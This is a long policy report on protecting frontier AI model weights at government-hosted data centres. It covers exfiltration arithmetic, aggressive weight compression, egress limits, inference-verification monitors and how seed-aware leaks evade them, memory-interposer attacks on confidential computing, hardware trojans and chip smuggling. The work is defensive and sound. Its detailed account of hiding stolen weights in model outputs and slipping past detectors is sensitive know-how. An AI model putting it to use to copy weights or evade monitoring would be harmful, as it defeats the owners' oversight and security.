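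Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal, though employers have a fair reason to ask about foreign ties, since a government can threaten an employee's relatives. Teixeira was an American with no foreign sponsor. Anthony Levandowski, who was sentenced to 18 months in prison for taking self-driving car secrets from Google, left to work for Uber, an American company (the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). Employers can watch for conduct that would be suspicious in anyone, such as a secret second job or a large transfer of files to a personal account. Google's employment agreement prohibited conflicting outside work, but the company seems to have relied on Ding to report it himself.

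## Copying weights out over the network

The large size of model weights helps protect them if the owner limits how fast data can leave. An ordinary office connection could send all of Ding's documents in seconds, but a thief who has broken into a server that holds model weights may have to send data for days or months, which gives the owner more time to notice.

### How long a theft takes

The calculation is simple:

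time = file size ÷ usable outgoing rate.

The usable rate is the amount of data a thief can send without anyone noticing, which may be far below what the cables can carry. Take the 2-terabyte weights file from earlier. If nobody limits or watches the traffic, a connection of 10 gigabits per second carries the whole file out in under half an hour. Now suppose that the site sends its customers 1 terabyte of answers a day, and that the thief can hide stolen data in 1% of this, or 10 gigabytes a day:

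2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 200 days.

By then the developer may have released a better model. But if the thief first compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size, the theft takes less than two weeks:

125 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 12.5 days.

Companies already compress models by a factor of two to four to run them more cheaply. They rarely go much further, because the chips have to use the compressed weights at full speed. A thief can compress the weights more than this if he accepts a file that is slow to unpack and needs repair afterwards.

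### How far weights can shrink

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested how much this freedom helps. They assumed an attacker who has broken into a server that answers customers' questions and can read the unencrypted weights, but is not on site and so can't plug in a drive. The owner inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the weights in normal-looking answers to fake customer accounts.

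The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, then briefly retrained them to recover lost performance. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. The last column shows scores for AQLM, a leading compression method designed for running models efficiently.

| Model | Bits per weight | Score with the study's method | Score with AQLM |
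|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters (56.5% uncompressed) | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| 7 billion parameters (70.5% uncompressed) | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

The smaller model lost 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. The reported compression is 16-fold, though from 16 bits it is closer to 14-fold. The retraining used to repair the model took about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used to train it. The same retraining applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than chance, so the repaired model's ability came from the compressed file.

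The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, although the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They also suggest that thieves could compress very large models 100-fold or more. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and nobody fully tested the compressed model's performance. A multiple-choice exam may also miss damage to harder skills, such as finishing a long programming task. However, a state could afford far more retraining than the researchers did, so its losses could be smaller than those in the table.

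Compression also helps the thief less if the company has already partly compressed the weights. Shrinking the 500-gigabyte version of the example model to 125 gigabytes reduces the amount of data by a factor of 4 rather than 16.

Brown and colleagues also estimated theft times for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes. They assumed up to 200,000 fake accounts, hidden data in up to a tenth of what each account receives, and compression to 1/32 of the original size. Putting the upper figures into their formula gives:

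| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| All that and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All that and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the chance of detection is assumed to be 0.1% each day, compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size raises the text-only thief's chance of finishing from about 0.2% to 83%. These estimates favor the thief, because the smaller model lost eight points at roughly this level of compression and the chance of detection is assumed to stay the same however much data the thief sends.

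In the table, one image a day speeds up the theft about 50-fold, more than compression does. A company could defend against this by putting its image and speech generators on separate machines and letting only text leave the servers that hold the language model's weights, as the study recommends.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. Anthropic had a preliminary version in place by May 2025. Most of the company's new controls followed established practice, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls this one of the more experimental. To set a limit, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, which also made suspicious traffic easier to detect. The company hoped eventually to lower the limit enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to copy the weights out before someone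 noticed.

A limit on outgoing traffic has to cover the whole site as well as each machine. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who takes control of 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Each server's traffic would look normal, and the theft could be over before anyone reacted. The owner also has to close simpler routes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a control that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter.

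It is hard to know how tight Anthropic's limits are now. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the limits were still among ten listed controls that August, but the company had redacted caveats on six of them without revealing which. Together, the ten controls are meant to stop criminals and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim that they would stop states using new attack methods, and it believes no other frontier developer could stop them either.

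### Training sites and serving sites

A site that only trains models can work under a much tighter limit on outgoing data than one that serves customers. Training brings in large amounts of data, but little has to leave except logs and progress measurements. If 1 gigabyte a day is enough for those, a thief using the entire allowance would need 2,000 days to remove the 2-terabyte file, or 125 days after 16-fold compression. A data diode could bring in the training text without opening any path out.

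A site that serves a model to users often sends out hundreds of gigabytes a day, so a cap on outbound data low enough to stop a thief from copying the weights slowly would block normal service too. Serving also puts weights in more places. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) note in *CLOAKLM* that developers tend to train on a few closely managed clusters, then copy the finished model to rented machines in many data centres, where it stays in memory for long periods.

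Training sites need some exceptions to the limit on outgoing data. The finished weights have to leave at least once, although a courier can carry them, as happened at Los Alamos. A company that splits one training run between distant sites must send large amounts of data between them, and a model that learns by using the web needs a connection to it. The owner can give each of these uses its own channel to a known destination and keep the general limit low.

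Los Alamos serves models on a machine with unusually few users. If 5,000 scientists each received ten pages of text a day, the machine would send out about 150 megabytes daily. A thief who could use all of that traffic would still need 36 years to copy out the uncompressed weights, or a little over two years for the compressed weights. At Savannah River, DOE could ask the tenant which halls will train models and which will serve them, and write a different limit into the lease for each.

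### Inspecting the answers

If a serving site can't reduce its traffic, it can reduce how much stolen data the traffic could hide. Simple filters flag strange text, such as long strings of numbers, but a capable thief can hide data in fluent sentences. Rinberg and colleagues instead check whether the model would have given each answer.

A model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. If the company records the question, the answer and the seed, a separate trusted machine can rerun a random sample of the exchanges and should get almost the same tokens. Some tokens may differ because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and a thief can hide data among these harmless differences.

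On a model with 30 billion parameters, the inspection method cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to below 0.5%. With about a terabyte of traffic a day, the minimum time to steal a 1-terabyte model would rise from about a day to more than 200 days. Compressing the weights 16-fold would reduce that to under two weeks, so inspection works best together with a tight limit on traffic.

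In an October 2026 follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr turned the 2025 method into a simple alarm and tested it on four models. The alarm missed every attack by a thief who couldn't see the seed, and it raised false alarms on nearly all the harmless traffic. Their new method adds up weak evidence over many answers. It caught all of those attacks, typically within 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms.

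A thief who knows the seed can hide better. On two of the four models the new method detected almost none of these attacks within 250 answers, even at the fastest leak tested, which on one of them was about 0.03 bits per token. To see how much that matters, suppose a company produces a trillion tokens a day and the thief has compressed the weights to 125 gigabytes, or 1 trillion bits:

1 trillion bits ÷ 0.03 bits per token ≈ 33 trillion tokens, or 33 days of the company's entire output.

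But the thief receives only the answers sent to the fake accounts. If those accounts get 0.2% of the output, stealing the weights takes about 45 years. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. The thief might then use the key to decrypt a copy of the weights obtained elsewhere.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by October 2026 the company had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. Keri Warr, a researcher on both detection papers, works at Anthropic.

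### Marking and altering the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three defenses that change the weights themselves:

- **Making weights harder to compress.** Extra training raised the size of the compressed file by only 3–10%, so a theft that took 100 days would take at most 110.
- **Changing the weights at intervals.** The owner can rearrange the numbers without affecting the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. The researchers found that an attacker can largely undo this, although recovering a whole model at once was much harder than recovering one layer.
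- **Marking each copy.** The owner makes tiny changes to the weights that record when and where the copy was in use. Adding a mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it without errors after retraining the model.

The researchers prefer marking the weights because it requires few resources and worked in their tests. OpenAI could give the copy at Los Alamos a different mark from those on its commercial servers, so that a stolen file could be traced to the site it came from. But a mark does not prevent theft, and the owner can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights, which a foreign intelligence service would presumably not release. The test was also fairly mild, since the retraining used 1.2 million tokens, whereas the study's own method for repairing the smaller compressed model used a billion. The researchers did not try to remove the mark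 deliberately.

### Scrambling the chip's memory

An attacker may also read weights from a chip's memory without breaking into the software that runs the model, for example from a neighboring company's machine or through a probe on the wiring. Normal software makes this easier by storing the weights in long, orderly blocks. CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, scatters pieces of the weights around the memory and can reshuffle them while the model is running. It also fills the connection between the chip and the rest of the computer with meaningless traffic, leaving less capacity for an attacker to copy weights out.

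The researchers tried to rebuild models from copies of a chip's memory. They recovered 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not recover even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. The extra traffic increased the time to extract 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. In a simulated wiretap of a small image classifier, the stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than chance.

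CloakLM adds little overhead. It did not measurably slow the models' answers when it reshuffled memory only occasionally. Loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and each shuffle took roughly 1.5 seconds per chip.

These results come from models of up to 30 billion parameters and from adapted versions of two known attacks. The scattered pieces still contain the real weights, so someone may find a faster way to reassemble them. CloakLM assumes the computer running the model is trustworthy, so it would not protect against the attacker in the compression study, who controls that computer. It also does not cover training, when the weights keep changing. CloakLM would suit a leased building with several tenants, where it could supplement confidential computing.

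### Ways around a limit

An egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive. Copying 2 terabytes at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes, and the 125-gigabyte version fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The compression study and the 2025 inspection study both leave physical theft out of their calculations. Preventing it depends on locked machines, searches at the exits and the safeguards against insiders that were needed in Google's case.

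An administrator with permission to raise the limit can also defeat it, as can anyone who gets an approved transfer sent to the wrong place. A thief can avoid the limit by stealing a copy of the same weights from a less secure site. Rivals who train their own models on the answers from a company's model can stay within the limit, because they take only what the company sends to any customer.

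## Physical attacks on AI chips

Limits on network traffic do little to stop someone who can open the server. Encryption protects weights while they are stored or transmitted, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing, a set of features in recent processors and GPUs, is meant to protect them during computation as well. In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to the machine bypassed it using inexpensive devices.

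### How confidential computing works

On an ordinary rented server, the host can read everything. It controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and the hypervisor can look into the memory of each. Confidential computing takes this ability away. For a developer that runs a model on someone else's machine, it works roughly like this:

1. The main processor starts a confidential virtual machine and creates an encryption key for its memory. The key stays inside the processor, where the host's staff and software can't read it.
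2. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to the memory modules, which are separate parts on the circuit board, and decrypts it on the way back.
3. The GPU starts in its own confidential mode. It agrees on session keys with the virtual machine, and they encrypt the commands and data that pass between them.
4. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report of what they are and what software they are running. The developer checks both from a distance.
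5. If the reports are in order, the developer sends the key that unlocks the weights. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU.

The host still supplies the power and carries the encrypted traffic, so it can see how much data moves and switch the machine off. It should not be able to see the weights, the users' questions or the answers.

Nvidia's confidential mode protects more on newer GPUs. On Blackwell GPUs, it also covers the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100, from the previous generation, encrypts neither those links nor its own memory. Venado's GPUs belong to the H100's generation. The mode also needs a main processor with matching features, such as recent ones from Intel and AMD, whereas Venado uses Nvidia's Grace processor.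 Los Alamos has not said whether it can hide OpenAI's weights from its administrators.

Developers want this technology because it would let them use hardware they do not own without handing over readable weights. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked it fourth in importance, and their report describes joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. They also see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. For example, security staff have to investigate a break-in without seeing inside the protected machine. Most of the work has focused on serving finished models, although training involves equally sensitive files.

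### What attestation proves

The signed reports are called attestation. Each Nvidia GPU has a factory-set secret identity key in its fuses, tiny elements that the maker can permanently set. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, to derive a second key for signing its reports. The developer follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia, then checks the signature and the measurements. The main processor has its own keys, which trace back to Intel or AMD.

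Attestation can detect a fake chip or altered firmware, but it doesn't normally show where the chip is or whether someone has attached a device to the memory beside it. A genuine, up-to-date processor gives the same report in an unsecured building as in a guarded server hall.

### The attacks on server memory

These attacks use interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot. The attacks exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out what some of them stand for. The processor also can't verify that the data it reads back is current.

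Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used a passive interposer, which only watches the traffic, in an attack they called WireTap. A team from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built an active interposer, which interferes with the traffic, for an attack called Battering RAM. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment for these two attacks at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven puts the cost of its own device at under 50 euros. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

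In October 2025 a team that included most of the WireTap researchers overcame that limitation with TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In September 2026 *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an active DDR5 device that someone can install in minutes. It drops chosen writes to memory, so a protected virtual machine keeps using old data. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which might have led to its detection, but DDRop runs at full speed.

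| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Up to about $1,000 | DDR4 | Secrets protected by Intel's SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | DDR4 | Power to read and change memory protected by SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
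| DDRop (2026) | "Low-cost" | DDR5 | Interference with protected machines on Intel and AMD; forged attestation on Intel's TDX |

TEE.fail required both physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which the researchers modified to steer the right data past their device. DDRop likewise uses functions that belong to the hypervisor. An attacker at a data centre would need both physical and administrative access to the machine, whether through one person or more.

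These attacks were all carried out in laboratories, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. But the university researchers who carried them out had small budgets, and an intelligence service could presumably do the same.

Some attacks on confidential computing need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. Guards and locked racks would not stop a hacker who had taken over the hypervisor.

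### What this means for Nvidia's protections

Nvidia's confidential mode depends on the computer's main processor, so TEE.fail could undermine it without breaking the GPU. The researchers forged the processor's report and combined it with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. Two applications accepted the pair while their work ran without any protection. A developer that relied on the same kind of check could send the key to its weights to a thief.

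A stolen Intel attestation key can also sign reports for any processor. A thief could therefore buy a similar server, extract its key and pose as a machine at Savannah River without visiting the site. The thief would still have to get the developer's software to connect to that server.

The best available defence is for the developer to keep a list of the particular processors it trusts, so that an attacker would have to tamper with a listed machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend this, and *TEE Anchor* proposes a way for an organisation to vouch for its own machines. Keeping such a list is easier at a government-hosted site than in a public cloud, because the operator should know which servers it has.

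An experiment from November 2026 showed that restrictions set in fuses may not stop an owner with time and skill, which is another reason to worry about physical access. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, found a way for someone holding a card from Nvidia's A100 generation to change fuses that the factory had left unset. Kate turned a restricted 8-gigabyte cryptocurrency-mining card into what is effectively an 80-gigabyte A100. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* values the mining card at about $2,500 and the A100 at about $20,000. The work did not reveal any secret keys, and Nvidia introduced confidential computing only in the next generation.

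### Why the makers exclude physical access

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results, but replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) pointed to a 2021 paper that set out the limits of its memory encryption, and declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public register of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the newer attack did not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announces no fixes, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a report from researchers including members of the Battering RAM team.

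An older version of Intel's SGX, for personal computers, resisted this class of attack because it varied the encryption with every write. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and server customers wanted about 1 terabyte, some 2,000 times as much. At that scale, checking that every piece of memory is current takes a lot of extra space and time. The encryption is built into the processor, and Intel has indicated that an update can't change it on existing chips. Intel does offer an integrity mode on some recent processors, which helps against the method used in Battering RAM.

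Chip makers also have a commercial reason to treat physical attacks as out of scope. Most buyers of server processors are companies that already guard their buildings, so they have little reason to pay for protection against their own technicians. Makers may still fix such an attack when the fix is inexpensive. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates that the company issued in December 2025 for a different attack that required physical access, although it considered that attack out of scope too.

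Excluding physical attacks on running hardware from the threat model is reasonable for a cloud company that owns its building and employs the people in it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that customers then trust the company not to attack the running hardware while distrusting its software. On leased government land, several companies may host the hardware, and outside repair staff, electricians and cooling engineers may work in the same rooms. The developer whose weights are on the machines may have no contract with most of these companies and workers.

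Intel advises anyone relying on its technology to understand how well the platform is physically protected. At Savannah River, a developer would need to know who may open a server, who watches them, and whether the same people can log in as administrators. DOE could require the tenant to assign repairs and administration to different people, and could forbid anyone to be alone with an open machine. Without such rules, the developer may have to trust a subcontractor it has never heard of, even when the attestation report shows no problems.

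### Tampering before delivery and during repair

An attacker can also alter equipment before it reaches the site. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the NSA intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installed surveillance tools and sent it on. The evidence is much weaker for Bloomberg's 2018 report that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon firmly denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards.

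Changing the design of an AI chip so that it leaks weights remains experimental. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious circuit built into the part of a device that transmits Wi-Fi. The circuit hid one byte of a model in each transmission, where a nearby receiver could collect it. It increased the logic used on the test chip by only about 1%, and under good conditions it could leak the largest of four small models within two hours.

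The prototype had no AI accelerator in it, because the test board was too small, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The method also scales badly. If a device sends 1,000 transmissions a second, the 2-terabyte example model would take:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000 bytes per second = 2 billion seconds, or about 63 years.

AI servers don't normally have Wi-Fi. A malicious circuit in a data centre would be more useful for leaking a 32-byte encryption key, or for making the chip fail on command. Nobody seems to have publicly documented a circuit of either kind in an AI chip, but such circuits would be hard to find.

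Buyers have several checks, each with a different blind spot:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection, including photographs and X-rays | Added parts, such as an interposer | Changes inside a chip |
| Sealed transport | Someone opening a crate on the way | Tampering before the crate was sealed |
| Signed firmware | Low-level software that the maker did not approve | Flaws in approved software, or a stolen signing key |
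| Custody records | Gaps in who held the equipment and when | A dishonest person who had it legitimately |

Inspection is the most useful of these four checks against the memory attacks, because an interposer sits visibly between a memory module and its slot. A technician can look for one by comparing the open server with a photograph of a clean server. All four checks are weak against a change made at the chip factory, so the buyer mostly has to trust the manufacturer.

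Repairs repeat the problem throughout a data centre's life. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At the same rate, a site with 500,000 chips would have:

220 ÷ 54 days × (500,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 124 faults a day.

Some of these failures need only a restart, but technicians would still be opening machines every day, too often to treat each visit as a special event. An operator can keep tested spare parts on site, so that outside technicians don't bring their own, and have a second person check each machine before it goes back into service. It can also require fresh attestation before a repaired server receives any weights. Failed drives should stay on site until someone destroys them. Returning GPUs to the maker is safer, because their working memory loses its contents without power.

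### Chips as stolen goods

The hardware is valuable even with no model on it. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 system holds 72 GPUs and reportedly costs about $3 million. If the chips at Savannah River were of this kind, the site would hold roughly:

500,000 chips ÷ 72 per rack ≈ 6,900 racks, worth about $21 billion.

A full rack is harder to steal than loose parts, because it weighs more than a tonne and is connected to liquid cooling. At about $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack, ten GPUs from a spares cupboard would be worth around $400,000. Ten are too few for frontier training, so thieves would mostly be after money. Accurate inventories and locked stores are the obvious precautions, though DOE did not ask for an inventory at Oak Ridge.

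The documented cases on a large scale are about smuggling, and the smugglers usually bought the chips:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. According to prosecutors, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.
- A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100 GPUs to China.
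- Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, in a case about servers worth some $390 million. The men had allegedly lied to suppliers about who would use them.

Chips are also lost to ordinary theft. In October 2021, thieves stole a truckload of Nvidia-based gaming cards owned by the American company EVGA on the way from San Francisco to Southern California.

None of these cases involved a government site, which is unsurprising because smugglers can order chips through a front company. Smugglers could still exploit a government-hosted site without its operator's knowledge. Someone might order extra servers in the tenant's name and divert them before delivery, or sell retired equipment to a buyer who ships it abroad. Custody records should therefore cover equipment from order to disposal.

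### Chips that report their location

Some American lawmakers want the chips themselves to help. The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have some way of verifying their location. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

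10 milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200 kilometres per millisecond = 1,000 kilometres.

That is enough to show that a chip in Tennessee is not in China, but not whether it is in the right building. The method also depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret, because a thief who extracted the key could respond from a computer near the server. A chip on a disconnected network, like Venado's, could not respond at all.

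Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes stronger compulsory controls, namely proposals for hardware that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's consent. Its concern about a single point of control is serious for a government site, where an enemy who gained control of such a switch could turn off the whole data centre. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could control, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged backdoors. The argument about a single point of control is weaker against location checks, because a chip that only reports its location can't be switched off that way.

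Voluntary checks have advanced further. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that lets customers monitor their GPUs, including their location. Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, several blockchain services began introducing location checks or lists of approved processors. These measures are meant to confirm that a server is in a secure data centre and not in an attacker's hands. That is closer to what an owner of model weights needs than an export inspector's check of which country a chip is in.

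### Secure weight modules

A stronger remedy would be to stop running the most valuable models on general-purpose servers. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues described how engineers might build a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the calculations inside. Their proposal develops a RAND recommendation from 2024.

Confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. A hardware module designed to protect the weights would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Users could send questions and receive answers, but the hardware would have no command for reading out the weights. The weights could be written to one area of memory once and not changed afterward, while a separate area would handle questions and answers. Fixed connections between the two areas would keep weights out of the second, and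 an independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip behaved unexpectedly.

The sealed case would help most against the attacks on server memory. The weights would never pass through an exposed memory slot, so an attacker would have nowhere to insert an interposer. If someone tried to open the case, the device would detect the intrusion and erase its secrets. Existing federal standards for tamper resistance were not written to address attacks by the strongest states, and leading firms estimate that developing protection against such attacks would take 18 months to 4 years. The complete module is probably several years from production.

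The proposed module still has several problems. The 2-terabyte example model needs about 21 of Venado's superchips, so a module would have to enclose many chips, or several modules would need well-protected links between them. Engineers could not open a faulty module and would have to rely on signed error reports. Nobody has yet shown that the loss of speed can be kept below about 10%, which is the proposal's target. The module would mainly run models that are already trained, so a training hall at Savannah River would need other protection.

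The module also would not stop a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving users less detail, adding slight noise to the output and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they regard this as an open problem. The experts ranked the module eighth in importance and left it off their list of the ten most cost-effective priorities.

The developer and the host would also have to agree on who holds the keys. With today's confidential computing, the hardware maker controls them by default. If OpenAI held the keys at Los Alamos, it could give the laboratory a model that administrators can run but can't copy. The laboratory would then want a guarantee that OpenAI could not use the same keys to lock out the laboratory's scientists.

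## Federal rules and guidance for securing AI data centres

The federal government began work on security standards for AI data centres in July 2025. By December 2026 it had a draft guideline, several presidential instructions and one law. Only the law is designed to make companies protect model weights, and it covers only AI that the Pentagon buys.

### The AI Action Plan

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration recommended "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". It gave the lead to the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models. Industry and federally funded research centres were to help.

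The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, recommends that data centres for military and intelligence use be able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly SL5 on RAND's scale. The plan covers private data centres on federal land under a different heading, where its security advice is mainly to keep out technology from hostile countries. A commercial tenant at Savannah River would therefore have to watch where its equipment came from, but the tougher standard was not meant for its data centre.

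The plan is also not formally binding and does not require agencies or companies to take specific actions, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out.

### NIST's draft guideline

NIST issued a draft guideline, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) starts from NIST's existing guidance on supercomputers and examines how AI data centres differ. The comparison makes sense because both connect many processors with very fast networks, and the supercomputer Venado runs an AI model.

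The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the fence, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staffing to a related project, although they do describe some threats from insiders and suppliers. They divide the computing environment into four zones. Their list of threats is arranged by type, and some threats affect several zones, but most belong mainly to one:

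| Zone | What it contains | Main threats | Recommended measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Gateways for users' questions and for data going in and out | Copying a model through its answers; prompts that override its instructions; floods of costly requests | Log questions and answers; screen prompts before the model sees them |
| Computing | AI chips, their memory and the links between them | Data left in a chip's memory for the next customer to read; escape from a virtual machine; altered firmware | Confidential computing; hardware that checks software before it runs |
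| Data storage | Training data, checkpoints and finished weights | Theft; poisoned training data; malicious models from public libraries | Records of who used each file and in which version |
| Management | Tools for configuring, monitoring and repairing the machines | Takeover of the controllers inside servers; insiders | Constant monitoring; human approval for critical actions |

The controllers in the last row are small, separate computers on a server's main circuit board. Administrators use them to restart the server, change its settings and install firmware remotely. The controllers run independently of the server's operating system, so an intruder who took one over could plant firmware that ordinary security software can't detect and that reinstalling the operating system wouldn't remove.

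Guo and Tomlinson also warn about silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns wrong results without an error message. Many such chips pass factory tests. The corruption is accidental, but it would complicate a search for sabotage at a weapons laboratory, because scientists who found a wrong result would have to work out whether a defective chip or an attacker had caused it.

The draft identifies several places where familiar controls are too weak:

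- **Firewalls** guard the boundary of a network and do little about an insider, a stolen password or an altered component.
- **Permission checks** on ordinary web services control which records and functions a user can reach. A prompt to an AI model can ask for almost anything, so there is less for such a check to work on.
- **Audits** usually describe a system on one particular day, while models, data and software in an AI data centre change all the time. Guo and Tomlinson want automatic logging wherever anyone touches the data.

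They propose to address the weakness of firewalls with "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and request each time, even those already inside the network. They expect this to keep an attacker from the model even after one component has failed. That is too optimistic about insiders. Linwei Ding had a valid account at Google, and his job gave him reasons to open many of the files he took, so he would have passed most of the checks.

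They also recommend confidential computing. The attacks on server memory showed that it works only if nobody can attach a device to the machine, but the draft leaves physical security to the related project.

### Who has to follow the draft?

Nobody has to follow NIST's guideline yet. Its main audience is federal agencies, and private organisations may use it voluntarily. NIST wrote it in response to a request for military and intelligence standards, but it doesn't automatically apply to military and intelligence networks, because NIST's standards apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve. Venado's classified network is presumably such a system.

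The draft has no security tiers either. Guo and Tomlinson consider it very important to categorise the security needs of raw data, partly processed data and weights, but leave that for later. They suggest limiting the rate of transfers into and out of "some high-security AI data centers" without defining high security or proposing a rate. An operator could not tell from the draft whether a hall that trains a frontier model needs more protection than one that runs a customer-service chatbot.

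Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version since.

Voluntary guidance from NIST often becomes compulsory later. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, cites SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which federal purchasing rules now impose on contractors. Wiley has a reason to emphasise the importance of NIST's drafts, because it helps companies comment on them, but the example is sound. DOE, whose request at Oak Ridge named no security standards, could speed up the process by naming the finished guideline in its leases.

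Wiley also observes that the draft treats security as shared among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model owners, but emphasises the operator more. This could be awkward on leased land, because the operator can control access to the building and monitor the network, while the model's owner decides how many copies of the weights exist and who else receives one.

### Traffic that never leaves the building

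*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that none were designed for training. One of the main gaps concerns where the traffic goes.

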